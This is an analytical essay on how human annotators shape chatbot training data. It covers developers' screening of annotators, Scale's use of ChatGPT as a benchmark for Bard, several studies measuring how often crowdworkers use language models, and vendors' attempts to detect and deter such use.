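### How much annotators decided for themselves

Anthropic largely let workers define helpfulness and harm. It hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller dataset that researchers had checked more closely. But when it first selected regular workers, about 20 people accounted for some 80% of its data. It chose regular workers for the quality and variety of their conversations, and didn't require them to share the researchers' preferences. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

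OpenAI and Meta screened candidates for agreement with their own teams. OpenAI's target was about 75% agreement with its researchers. Meta gave candidates four tests, the first of which covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The third had 31 questions about the quality of answers, and to pass, a candidate had to match the Meta team's earlier judgments on at least 27 (87%).

A developer that screens this strictly can end up with annotators who share its taste, even when a vendor supplies them. The makeup of the vendor's pool then matters less, because the screening removes people who disagree with the developer.

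The developers also differed in how they handled answers of similar quality. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark them as ties and dropped the ties from the training data. Anthropic left out comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference. Meta made annotators choose every time, though they could label the chosen answer "negligibly better" or say that they were unsure.

When two answers contain the same facts, a forced choice between them might reflect little except the annotator's taste in style. But Meta's results suggest these tastes weren't very consistent. Its helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of annotators' strong preferences about helpfulness but only 55% of the weakest ones, barely better than chance.

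Annotators with detailed guidelines still have to use personal judgment. A reviewer on Project Lily told 404 Media that the rules keep changing and often contradict themselves. When two rules conflict, a contractor may decide by personal taste.

### What three clients wanted from Scale

Ticong's article summarises a Business Insider investigation of 85 documents, thousands of pages in all, that Scale had stored in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. At least seven were manuals for work on Bard, with advice on weaknesses such as its difficulty with complex questions. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech and standards for how expressive it should be. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had at least ten projects. One, Project Xylophone, used 700 prompts to improve conversation quality across a wide range of topics.

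So three competitors were using one vendor for rather different jobs. Xylophone comes closest to shaping a persona, and every chatbot maker wants good conversation. But a list of prompts doesn't show which replies the client would reward.

xAI did want Grok to be different in at least one respect. It told its own annotators, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, which carries a separate Business Insider report. Elon Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots such as ChatGPT that he considers "woke". These tutors belonged to xAI rather than Scale, so their instructions can't show whether contractors at a shared vendor would have produced a different persona. They do show a developer asking for one.

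### Vendors or developers?

When assistants share traits that the guidelines name, similar goals among developers explain the similarity better than a shared vendor does. OpenAI and Anthropic published their early instructions only about a month apart. Both had hired through Upwork, but about 80% of Anthropic's data came from workers it recruited in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short paid tasks. Few of the contractors in OpenAI's survey were American. Both companies still asked these different workforces for much the same things. Their researchers shared a vocabulary, and Anthropic's paper discusses InstructGPT as closely related work.

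Google's requirements for Bard likewise went to workers at several companies. Appen and Accenture supplied thousands of reviewers, some of whom had minimal training and earned as little as $14 an hour. Scale's contractors worked from their own manuals. Mercor organises the work on Project Lily, but the contractors are correcting faults for which the public had criticised OpenAI.

The choice of vendor may still affect a model. Meta observed that models could perform markedly differently depending on which platform or vendor supplied the annotations. This was a general observation about performance, not tone, and Meta gave no separate results for each vendor. But if the choice of vendor affects how well a model answers, it might also affect how the model sounds, and two developers with the same vendor would share that effect.

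Such an effect could be largest where the guidelines give no instructions. The published extracts don't prescribe dashes, bulleted lists or grouping things in threes. On these points, annotators had to follow their own preferences or choose among the responses the model produced.

Public preference data can also link developers that share neither a vendor nor instructions. According to Meta's paper, the company combined its own 1.4 million comparisons with public data from other developers, including about 166,000 comparisons from Anthropic and 190,000 from OpenAI. It trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness data, so the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers helped determine which refusals scored well at Meta. This might be one reason Llama 2-Chat called itself "just an AI", although the phrase could also have come from pretraining or from Meta's own annotators.

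### Bard measured against ChatGPT

Developers can also become more alike by trying to beat one another. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale's contractors had used ChatGPT in their work on Bard two years earlier. According to internal documents described in Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework*, the contractors generated thousands of answers with ChatGPT, compared them with Bard's, and used the results to improve Bard's answers until they were at least as good as ChatGPT's.

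Scale's managers acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers were more effective, with better formatting and interesting facts. The contractors' task was to make Bard better than GPT-4, the most capable model behind ChatGPT at the time, and they could earn a 15% bonus.

ChatGPT's style could pass to Bard through such a project even if nobody copied a sentence. For example, a contractor might have to rewrite Bard's answer to a question about the causes of the First World War. Bard's answer is three dense but correct paragraphs, while ChatGPT's has a one-sentence overview, five causes under bold headings and a detail about the archduke's driver taking a wrong turn. The contractor knows that a reviewer will compare the rewrite with ChatGPT's answer and that winning may bring extra pay, so they break up the paragraphs, add headings and look for a striking detail of their own. Software that searches for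 copied text would find none, but the new answer has the same layout and rhythm as ChatGPT's.

The comparison can also act as a filter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 rewrites have headings and 60 don't. Reviewers prefer 60% of the rewrites with headings to ChatGPT's answer, but only 30% of those without. That gives 24 winners with headings and 18 without. If the developer keeps only the winners, the share with headings rises from 40% to 57%, even if no contractor has changed how they write. If contractors then write their next batch in the new proportion and reviewers judge as before, the share among the winners reaches 73%.

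The style can then reach the model if the developer uses the rewrites as demonstration data or the reviewers' choices as preference data. Even if the developer trains on neither, it might tell contractors that Bard keeps losing on presentation and ask for headings in the next set of guidelines. ChatGPT would then have influenced the training data without contributing any text to it.

Scale and Google denied that they had used ChatGPT's answers to train Bard. Their defence depends on the distinction between evaluation data, which a developer uses to measure a model, and training data, which changes the model's parameters. Developers often test their models against competitors, and a spreadsheet of wins and losses against GPT-4 doesn't change Bard by itself.

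But the distinction answers the charge of copying better than the charge of imitation. If contractors rewrite answers with a rival's work in front of them, and can earn more by beating it, the evaluation affects what they write. If a developer then trains on the rewrites, its training set will contain no ChatGPT text but will show clear signs of ChatGPT's influence. Windows Central describes the work as an effort to "train and improve" Bard, though that phrase doesn't establish whether Google trained on the rewrites themselves.

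OpenAI's 2023 terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Pasting ChatGPT's answers into Bard's training data would have broken that rule. It is less clear whether the rule also covered using those answers as a standard to beat, because this helps develop a competing model without training it on the output.

Training an assistant to beat a rival needn't make it resemble the rival in every respect. A contractor might beat a long ChatGPT answer by writing a shorter one or by correcting a mistake. Reviewers reward the answers they prefer, whether or not those resemble ChatGPT's, so Bard would become more like ChatGPT only where reviewers already thought ChatGPT was better. According to Scale's managers, reviewers thought ChatGPT's formatting was better.

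Some of Bard's resemblance to ChatGPT might have appeared even if reviewers had never compared their answers. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, on the preferences of people it hired partly through Scale. If Scale's later reviewers had similar tastes, they could have pushed Bard in the same direction. The shared vendor would then partly explain the resemblance.

Google later used another competitor in much the same way. Ammon News' *Google is using Anthropic's Claude to improve its Gemini AI*, which retells a TechCrunch report, describes contractors comparing answers from Gemini, Bard's successor, with answers from Anthropic's Claude. They had up to 30 minutes for each prompt and scored the answers on criteria that included accuracy, truthfulness and verbosity. Unlike accuracy, verbosity is partly a matter of taste, so if reviewers like the length of Claude's answers,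 Gemini can score better by matching it. Google declined to confirm whether it had Anthropic's permission for this.

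## How many crowdworkers use language models: the measurements

Scale's contractors used ChatGPT on the Bard project because the project called for it. It is harder to find out how often workers use a chatbot on their own initiative. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure this among crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks on open platforms. Most of the researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, which caters to academic research, and some chose a task that a chatbot does well. None of their figures measures how often workers use chatbots to produce commercial training data.

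### Summaries of medical abstracts

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early and much-quoted estimate that 33–46% of crowdworkers used language models on a summarization task. Around 1 June 2023, the team paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to condense an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into about 100 words. Horta Ribeiro had run a similar task in 2019, so the team also had older summaries that people had certainly written themselves. In the new round, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, of which 46 remained after duplicates were removed.

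GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. So they trained their own classifier, a program that gives each text a probability of being synthetic (written by a language model). Its examples were the 16 original abstracts, 128 of the older human summaries and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. It was right on 99% of the examples held back from training.

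The researchers found that 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) had a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) had one above 98%. The range of 33–46% therefore comes from using two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is wider, with 95% confidence intervals of 31–61% for the 50% cut-off and 20–45% for the 98% cut-off.

The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, including all 15 that the classifier labelled synthetic at the strict cut-off. The classifier labelled the five summaries with no pasted text human. This is only weak evidence that it is accurate, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 20% of human texts would still get all five right about a third of the time.

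Many workers pasted phrases from the abstract itself, so pasting alone doesn't prove that a worker used ChatGPT. But 13 of the pasted summaries had little text in common with the abstract. The classifier labelled ten of these synthetic, so the pasted text had probably come from a chatbot.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific on 3 July 2023. Among 168 workers who received no instructions about chatbots, they estimated that 33–35% of the summaries were synthetic. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text, but only 9% of the others. It had no information about pasting, so this gap is good evidence that it was detecting a real difference in the text. The estimate from GPTZero was 28.5%. The later journal version reports 161 workers but the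 same main estimates.

### From flagged texts to a prevalence

A classifier makes mistakes, so the share of texts it flags isn't the share that a chatbot wrote. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated the Prolific figure in three ways.

Simple counting, which treats every summary the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be synthetic as synthetic, put the share at 33.3% (confidence interval 25.9–40.1%). This method ignores the classifier's confidence, so a summary rated 51% counts as much as one rated 99%.

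Calibrated averaging adds up the probabilities instead. If four summaries have probabilities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, counting gives two out of four, or 50%, while averaging gives 1.9 out of four, or 47.5%. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the texts given a probability of 0.7 are synthetic. The researchers therefore rescaled the classifier's scores to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. Averaging then gave 35.2% (29.8–40.6%).

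Their last method corrects the count for known error rates. Let p be the true share of synthetic texts, t the true positive rate (the share of synthetic texts that the classifier flags) and f the false positive rate (the share of human texts that it flags by mistake). The share it flags in total, q, is then

q = pt + (1 − p)f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a classifier flags 33% of texts, and that it catches 85% of synthetic texts but wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The true synthetic share is then (33 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 35%. In a batch of 100 texts, the classifier would catch about 30 of the 35 synthetic ones and wrongly flag about three of the 65 human ones, for a total of 33. The misses and false flags nearly cancel out. Veselovsky and colleagues' correction likewise moved their estimate only slightly, to 35.4% (27.8–43.0%).

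The answer changes a great deal if the error rates are wrong. The table keeps q at 33%:

| False positive rate f | Estimate if t is 85% | Estimate if t is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 55% |
| 5% | 35% | 51% |
| 10% | 31% | 46% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 5% | 10% |

The Prolific data allow a rough check on f. If everyone who didn't paste wrote their own summary, the 9% flagged in that group were all false positives. Setting f to 9% and t to 97%, roughly the classifier's t in testing, lowers the estimate from 35% to about 28%. But some of those workers may have retyped a chatbot's answer, in which case f is lower and the estimate should fall by less.

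False positives matter most when few people use chatbots. If 1% of texts are synthetic, a classifier with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 85% flags 5.8% of all texts, and people wrote about 85% of those it flags.

### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction assumes that a classifier makes errors at the same rate on new texts as on the texts used to test it. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) show in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* that this assumption can be badly wrong. They asked four OpenAI models to judge answers from seven surveys. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer from them that a model flagged was almost certainly a false positive.

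GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, flagging an average of 6% of the 2021 answers, with a range of 1% to 14% between surveys. GPT-4 flagged 42%. In the three surveys from 2023 and 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged an average of 31% and GPT-4 flagged 54%. If each model kept the same average false positive rate and caught every synthetic answer, the formula puts the synthetic share at 26% using GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures and 20% using GPT-4's. If the models missed some synthetic answers, the true share was higher.

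In one of the later surveys, about energy, GPT-4 flagged 32% of answers. That is less than its average for 2021, so the formula gives a negative number of chatbot users. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49% of the same answers. The answers averaged 14 words, about half the length of those in most of the other surveys, which may have made them harder to judge. The rise after 2022 probably reflects real chatbot use, but the estimated percentage depends heavily on the detector.

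The true positive rate also varies with how people use the chatbot. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on survey answers from before 2020 and on AI versions of them. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random AI answer more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detectors scored 0.79–0.93 when a model had written the whole answer, but only 0.55–0.74 when it had polished a person's draft.

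The detectors did worst when an AI agent imitated one respondent throughout a survey. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human respondents, the best existing detectors caught 12% of these agents. In the formula, t − f is then 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points, so a one-point error in q changes the estimate by about 14 points.

### What workers admit

Researchers can ask workers directly whether they use language models instead of relying on classifiers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers surveyed around 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting this wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024).

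This 34% is the share of people who had ever used a language model on such questions, so it does not confirm the earlier third, which was the share of answers that a model had written. About a quarter of participants said they used one sometimes, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often. The most common reason was wanting help to express their thoughts, so some of these answers may contain a person's own ideas in a model's words.

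Workers also have reasons to deny using chatbots. In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues ran a second experiment on Prolific, mainly to test ways of deterring chatbot use. Afterwards they asked workers whether they had used one, and promised that a yes wouldn't affect their pay or accounts. In the group that faced no restrictions, the classifier's estimate of chatbot use was 27.6%, but only 15.8% of workers admitted it. Across the whole experiment, strict checks identified 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using a model.

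In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues recruited 2,500 Prolific workers for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study on the platform, and about 11% said yes. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them, which let them answer without revealing whether they had used AI. Only some lists included the statement about AI, so the difference between the average counts estimates the share of people it applied to. For example, averages of 1.40 without the statement and 1.54 with it would give an estimate of 14%.

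The real estimate was also 14%, and the difference from the direct answers was small enough to be due to chance. Fear of exposure therefore doesn't seem to explain why so few people said yes. The drop from 34% doesn't show that chatbot use has fallen, because the two surveys had different samples and asked different questions.

### Keystrokes and pasted text

Keystroke logs don't depend on participants' honesty or writing style, but they record only how participants entered their text. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, logged copying and pasting in a pilot study on Prolific. On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied, pasted or did both. Some of the answers had obviously come from a language model, but people also copy text to translate it or look something up. The 45% figure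 therefore suggests that language model use may be a problem, but doesn't estimate how common it is.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) reports a stricter test on 928 participants in three Prolific studies from May to July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked by hand whether the recorded keystrokes could have produced each flagged answer. About 9% of participants had submitted answers consistent with AI help or another outside source, despite measures in the studies to deter this.

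Measured use of language models can vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once for each open-ended question, or admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

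The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but other problems with Mechanical Turk might explain it. About 41% of its participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Self-reports of model use were also unreliable. None of the 150 people in Xu and Malkin's three Prolific groups admitted using a model, although the pasting rules had flagged a few of them. On Mechanical Turk 39% admitted it, but some may have been clicking at random.

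Programs that complete whole surveys on their own are a separate and apparently smaller problem. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues checked about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1% as likely non-human, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. On Mechanical Turk, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged answers were poor, which suggested they came from older scripts rather than modern chatbots. Prolific paid for the study and hasn't let outsiders test its detector.

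### Matching chat histories to tasks

The most direct evidence comes from the other part of Sehgal and colleagues' work. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly, and records of 712,930 tasks that these people started on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026, so they could look for messages these people sent to ChatGPT while a task was open.

They found such messages during 12,564 tasks, or 1.76%. Some were unrelated to the task, so they used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of what the participant was supposed to provide. By this measure, it had in 7,100 tasks, or 1.0% (0.72–1.32%). One of the researchers labelled 100 tasks by hand, and the labels matched the model's on 88. Classification errors can't have hidden much ChatGPT use, because even counting every task with an overlapping message would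 raise the rate only to 1.76%.

Yet 68% of the same people had used ChatGPT on at least one task. The two figures are consistent because each person had done about 1,750 tasks on average, which gave them many chances to use it once. Only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their tasks. Twenty-one people (5% of the group) accounted for 64% of the assisted tasks.

These histories suggest that workers under-report even occasional use. In a follow-up to the July survey, 63% of respondents said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of weekly users have used it on a Prolific task, then at least 43% of all workers have used it on one, three times the 14% from the list method. The people who shared their histories may be unusually active on Prolific, which would make 43% too high. Other workers may have forgotten one or two uses among hundreds of tasks.

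The histories could also miss some use, because about three-quarters of the group used another chatbot more than once a month and Sehgal and colleagues didn't collect those conversations. Even if people had used other chatbots on an equal number of additional tasks, the rate would be only about 2%. The histories also can't show whether someone submitted ChatGPT's answer.

A rate of 1% across all tasks is compatible with a rate of about a third on summaries of medical abstracts, because the Prolific tasks came from more than 127,000 studies of many kinds and use could be much heavier than average on long writing tasks. But about half of the tasks done with chatbot help involved choices, ratings or exact answers rather than writing. Veselovsky and colleagues had predicted in the journal version of their study that workers would start using models for such tasks.

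### What researchers notice

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen signs of language model use in their data.

That figure is a share of researchers rather than workers, so it can be high even when few answers are synthetic. If 1% of answers are synthetic, a researcher who collects 100 has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. The figure also depends on what researchers recognise. Of the 44, 28 had noticed an AI-like style, 28 had noticed unusually fast work, and only five had used automatic detectors. Sightings were more common among researchers with over five years' experience (60%), who may have been better at spotting model text or may have run more studies. People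 worried about the problem were also more likely to answer the survey.

Speed is a doubtful clue to whether a worker used a language model. In Veselovsky and colleagues' second Prolific experiment, workers who admitted using a model took 22% less time than the others. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users typically took longer, about ten minutes rather than six, although that difference could be due to chance.

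The main results count different things:

| Study | Platform and date | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries classed as synthetic | 33–46% of 46 |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries classed as synthetic | 33–35% of 168 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk and Prolific, 2023–24 | Survey answers flagged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31%, average of three surveys |
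| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific, published 2025 | People who said they had ever used a model on open-ended questions | 34% of about 800 |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, mid-2025 | People whose keystrokes didn't match their answers | About 9% of 928 |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific and Mechanical Turk, mid-2025 | People flagged by pasting or their own admission | 8% of 50 and 84% of 49 |
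| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–26 | Tasks on which ChatGPT supplied content | 1.0% of 712,930 |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, July 2026 | People who reported ever using AI on a study | 11% asked directly, 14% by the list method |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Various, 2025–26 | Researchers who had seen model use | 44 of 100 |

### From research platforms to training data

These measurements show that some paid workers use chatbots without being asked to, and that the rate varies widely with the platform and the task. The rate for the companies that train assistants is still unknown, and can't be estimated from these measurements, because data vendors recruit, pay and check their workers differently from Prolific and give them different work.

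Some of those differences could make chatbot use more common on training projects. ChatGPT is designed to answer users' questions, so writing a model answer suits it at least as well as summarising an abstract. Sehgal and colleagues also found more ChatGPT use on tasks that took longer or paid better, and training projects often do both. Other differences could make chatbot use less common. A contractor with steady, well-paid work has more to lose than someone filling in a five-minute survey, and many projects now require problems that current models can't solve.

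Mechanical Turk supplied most of the data for Anthropic's early assistant, but Anthropic published that work in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The high rates of language model use on Mechanical Turk since 2023 therefore don't apply to that dataset.

The effect on a model depends on the share of training examples that a chatbot wrote, not the share of workers who have ever used one. When a third of a project's workers use a chatbot, it writes 1% of the data if each of them uses it for 3% of their answers, but a third of the data if they use it for every answer.

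Averages may also be a poor guide to a single project, because a few people do most of the pasting. If a developer today picked 40 people, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, at random from a pool with 5% heavy users, as in Sehgal and colleagues' group, the team would include two heavy users on average, but about one team in eight would have none. Two projects at the same vendor could therefore contain very different amounts of chatbot text.

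## Chatbot use on commercial training projects, and attempts to stop it

Most of the evidence about commercial projects comes from journalists and concerns Scale and Mercor. Some contractors have passed off chatbot output as their own work, and vendors have removed people for it. Nobody has published the share of delivered training data that chatbots wrote.

### Spam on a Google project

Scale ran a programme called "Bulba Experts", in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. published an investigation based on internal documents about it, which Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with "spam", a term that in the documents covered gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". The thought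 processes were probably explanations that contributors had to write for their answers. Supervisors received so much AI text that the advice to them was to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. (Scale's contractors also used ChatGPT on the Bard comparison project, but there it was part of the job.)

The documents are fairly strong evidence, because Scale had no obvious reason to invent a spam problem in files it didn't expect outsiders to read. But they class both chatbot text and gibberish as spam, so even an exact count of spammers wouldn't show how many used chatbots.

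Former workers' memories are weaker evidence. An unnamed former manager, who had reviewed contributors' work for Remotasks, told Inc. that nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees clients asked for. The manager also recalled that Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team.

Scale had trouble keeping spammers out. Some memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Some people Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides where an internet connection comes from. Others could have used the trade in accounts that AlgorithmWatch uncovered.

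Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Scale did not deny in this statement that contributors submitted spam. Former contractors said that spammers often got paid because it was almost impossible to catch them all. Scale may have removed some of that work after paying for it, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

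The Scale files that anyone with the link could open also contain signs of a crackdown. According to Ticong, spreadsheets labelled some contractors "cheating", and one file was titled "move all cheating taskers". Other files listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Some of the cheating may not have involved chatbots.

### Removals from OpenAI's projects

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had lost their places for using AI. One described seeing it "all the time" and said that, in a group of thousands, "tons" of people had been caught. Contractors may notice that colleagues have gone, but they can't reliably count them. One document put the workforce on some projects at more than 10,000, so even 100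 removals would be less than 1%.

The best-supported case is that of a single contractor who admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the contractor's work. People seldom invent confessions that make them look bad, and the letter is consistent with this one.

Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one, but it gave no numbers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that OpenAI did not comment in detail and that Cox's reporting doesn't show any damage to OpenAI's models.

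Some contractors on these projects review the work of others, partly to catch AI use. Under their instructions, they may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation, or detectors such as GPTZero, which are deemed unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, many em dashes and suspiciously quick work, and judge the overall pattern rather than any one clue. They may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would help contractors hide AI use. In Slack channels, contractors post examples and ask one another, "Is this AI?" One of Cox's sources said that the answer was usually yes, though people presumably post only examples that already look odd.

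Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and was sabotaging the data without using a chatbot. This person either chose between answers at random or picked the worst one.

### What developers can check

NVIDIA, which publishes some of its preference data, describes one of its own annotation projects in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The project had more than 6,400 annotators, recruited through Scale and another vendor, Translated. They could search the web to check facts but weren't allowed to use language models. The researchers also took conversations from public collections of ChatGPT logs and, to avoid using ChatGPT's writing, replaced its earlier replies with text from other models. The paper is good evidence that the ban existed, but not of how many annotators obeyed it.

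The checks on such data can be extensive. About 1,000 American annotators worked through Scale on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (2024), and at least two people reviewed each annotation. Scale and NVIDIA together discarded about half of all annotations. They were looking for careless work and for annotators who often disagreed with others, so the discarded half isn't an estimate of chatbot use.

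Lambert, who bought preference data from vendors while working at Hugging Face, is more pessimistic. In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, Lambert writes that it is increasingly hard to guarantee that a vendor's data doesn't come partly or wholly from a language model. This is a buyer's opinion rather than a measurement. Lambert expects the uncertainty to push some buyers to generate data with a language model themselves, which is cheaper and lets them know where the data came from.

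### Why contractors use chatbots

Pay per task gives contractors an incentive to use chatbots. A contractor paid $10 for an answer that takes half an hour to write earns $20 an hour, or $60 an hour if a chatbot cuts the time to ten minutes. Hourly pay weakens this incentive, but a time limit can restore it, because a slow writer may have to choose between using a chatbot and leaving the task unfinished. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelance journalist who did most of her Outlier work in 30-minute blocks, usually for $17 to $20 an hour.

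Guidelines can add to the temptation to use a chatbot by rewarding polished prose, which chatbots produce easily. Checks on content may not help much. In the 2023 Prolific experiments, Veselovsky and colleagues measured what share of the original abstract's keywords, such as terms for the patients, treatment and results, each summary kept. Summaries that their classifier labelled synthetic kept 40%, compared with 31% for those labelled human, so a reviewer who checked only for those facts would have preferred the summaries labelled synthetic.

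### Bans and hurdles

Veselovsky and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of ways to deter chatbot use. On 23 July 2023 they paid 720 Prolific workers £10 an hour to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words. They randomly assigned the workers to nine groups of about 80, one for each combination of three forms of request and three levels of difficulty.

A third of the workers read only the ordinary instructions. Another third also read an indirect request, which asked for the best possible human responses and told them to use their own words. The rest read a direct ban on ChatGPT and other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring the workers. In each group, some workers had no technical restrictions, some saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy its text, and some worked on a page with copying and pasting disabled.

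The table gives the share of summaries that a chatbot wrote, as estimated by the researchers' classifier:

| Request | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct ban | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct ban combined with an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Averaged across the combinations tested, the image lowered use by about 8 percentage points, disabling copy and paste by 7, and the direct ban by 6. The indirect request lowered it by 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

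Chatbot use may have fallen by more than the table suggests. In the earlier Prolific study, the classifier flagged 9% of summaries whose writers hadn't pasted anything, and some of those were probably false alarms, which neither a ban nor a hurdle can reduce. If false alarms make up several percentage points of every figure in the table, the combined measures prevented more than half of actual chatbot use.

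Among workers who faced no technical hurdle, the direct ban cut the share who admitted using a chatbot from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate of chatbot use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The groups are small, so these figures are rough, but the ban seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use, even though the researchers had promised not to penalise anyone. A contractor at Mercor, who would be removed for using a chatbot, has much more reason to hide it.

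The researchers used two strict checks that seldom flag an honest worker. One looked for four blank lines that ChatGPT's web page could add to copied text. The other flagged anyone who finished faster than a person reading 400 words a minute and typing 80, which is less than two and a quarter minutes for a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary. Only 11 of the 31 workers flagged by these checks admitted using a chatbot. Another 31 people admitted it although neither the checks nor the classifier had flagged them.

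Disabling copy and paste makes these checks less useful. In the group that faced both this hurdle and the direct ban, the strict checks flagged nobody, while the classifier still estimated chatbot use at 15.8%. Workers who can't paste have to retype ChatGPT's answer, so they don't leave its blank lines in the text and their speed looks more normal. In the groups with a technical hurdle, suspected chatbot users no longer saved a statistically significant amount of time. That probably helps to explain why hurdles deter people, but it also means that blank lines and unusual speed, two of a vendor's best clues, are less useful for detecting those who still use chatbots.

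The ban also seemed to make the summaries worse, as workers who read it kept 5.8% fewer keywords. Fewer chatbot summaries would explain some of that drop, but Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar one when they looked only at summaries classed as human. They suspect that honest workers became wary of copying phrases from the abstract. Because the keyword measure favours copied wording, it may overstate the decline in quality.

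Both hurdles are weaker now than in 2023. Chatbots can read images, and some tools rewrite selected text without copying or pasting. Researchers use warnings more often than technical hurdles. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen signs of model use, and 31 of them had taken precautions. Of these, 21 had warned workers against using models, and ten had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues worry that a warning might give workers the idea of using one.

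Contractors would find it harder to hide chatbot use if they worked in a shared room, though a vendor could hardly arrange this for 10,000 people. Interconnects quotes a report by The Information that Scale flew dozens of its best contractors to Austin and Jacksonville for several days of writing essays and rating answers. About 50 of those in Austin worked on Bard. Scale's purpose was to build camaraderie.

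### Why detectors miss edited text

Detectors work best when a person or a model wrote the whole text, but a contractor may have a chatbot polish a few sentences or may rewrite a chatbot's draft by hand.

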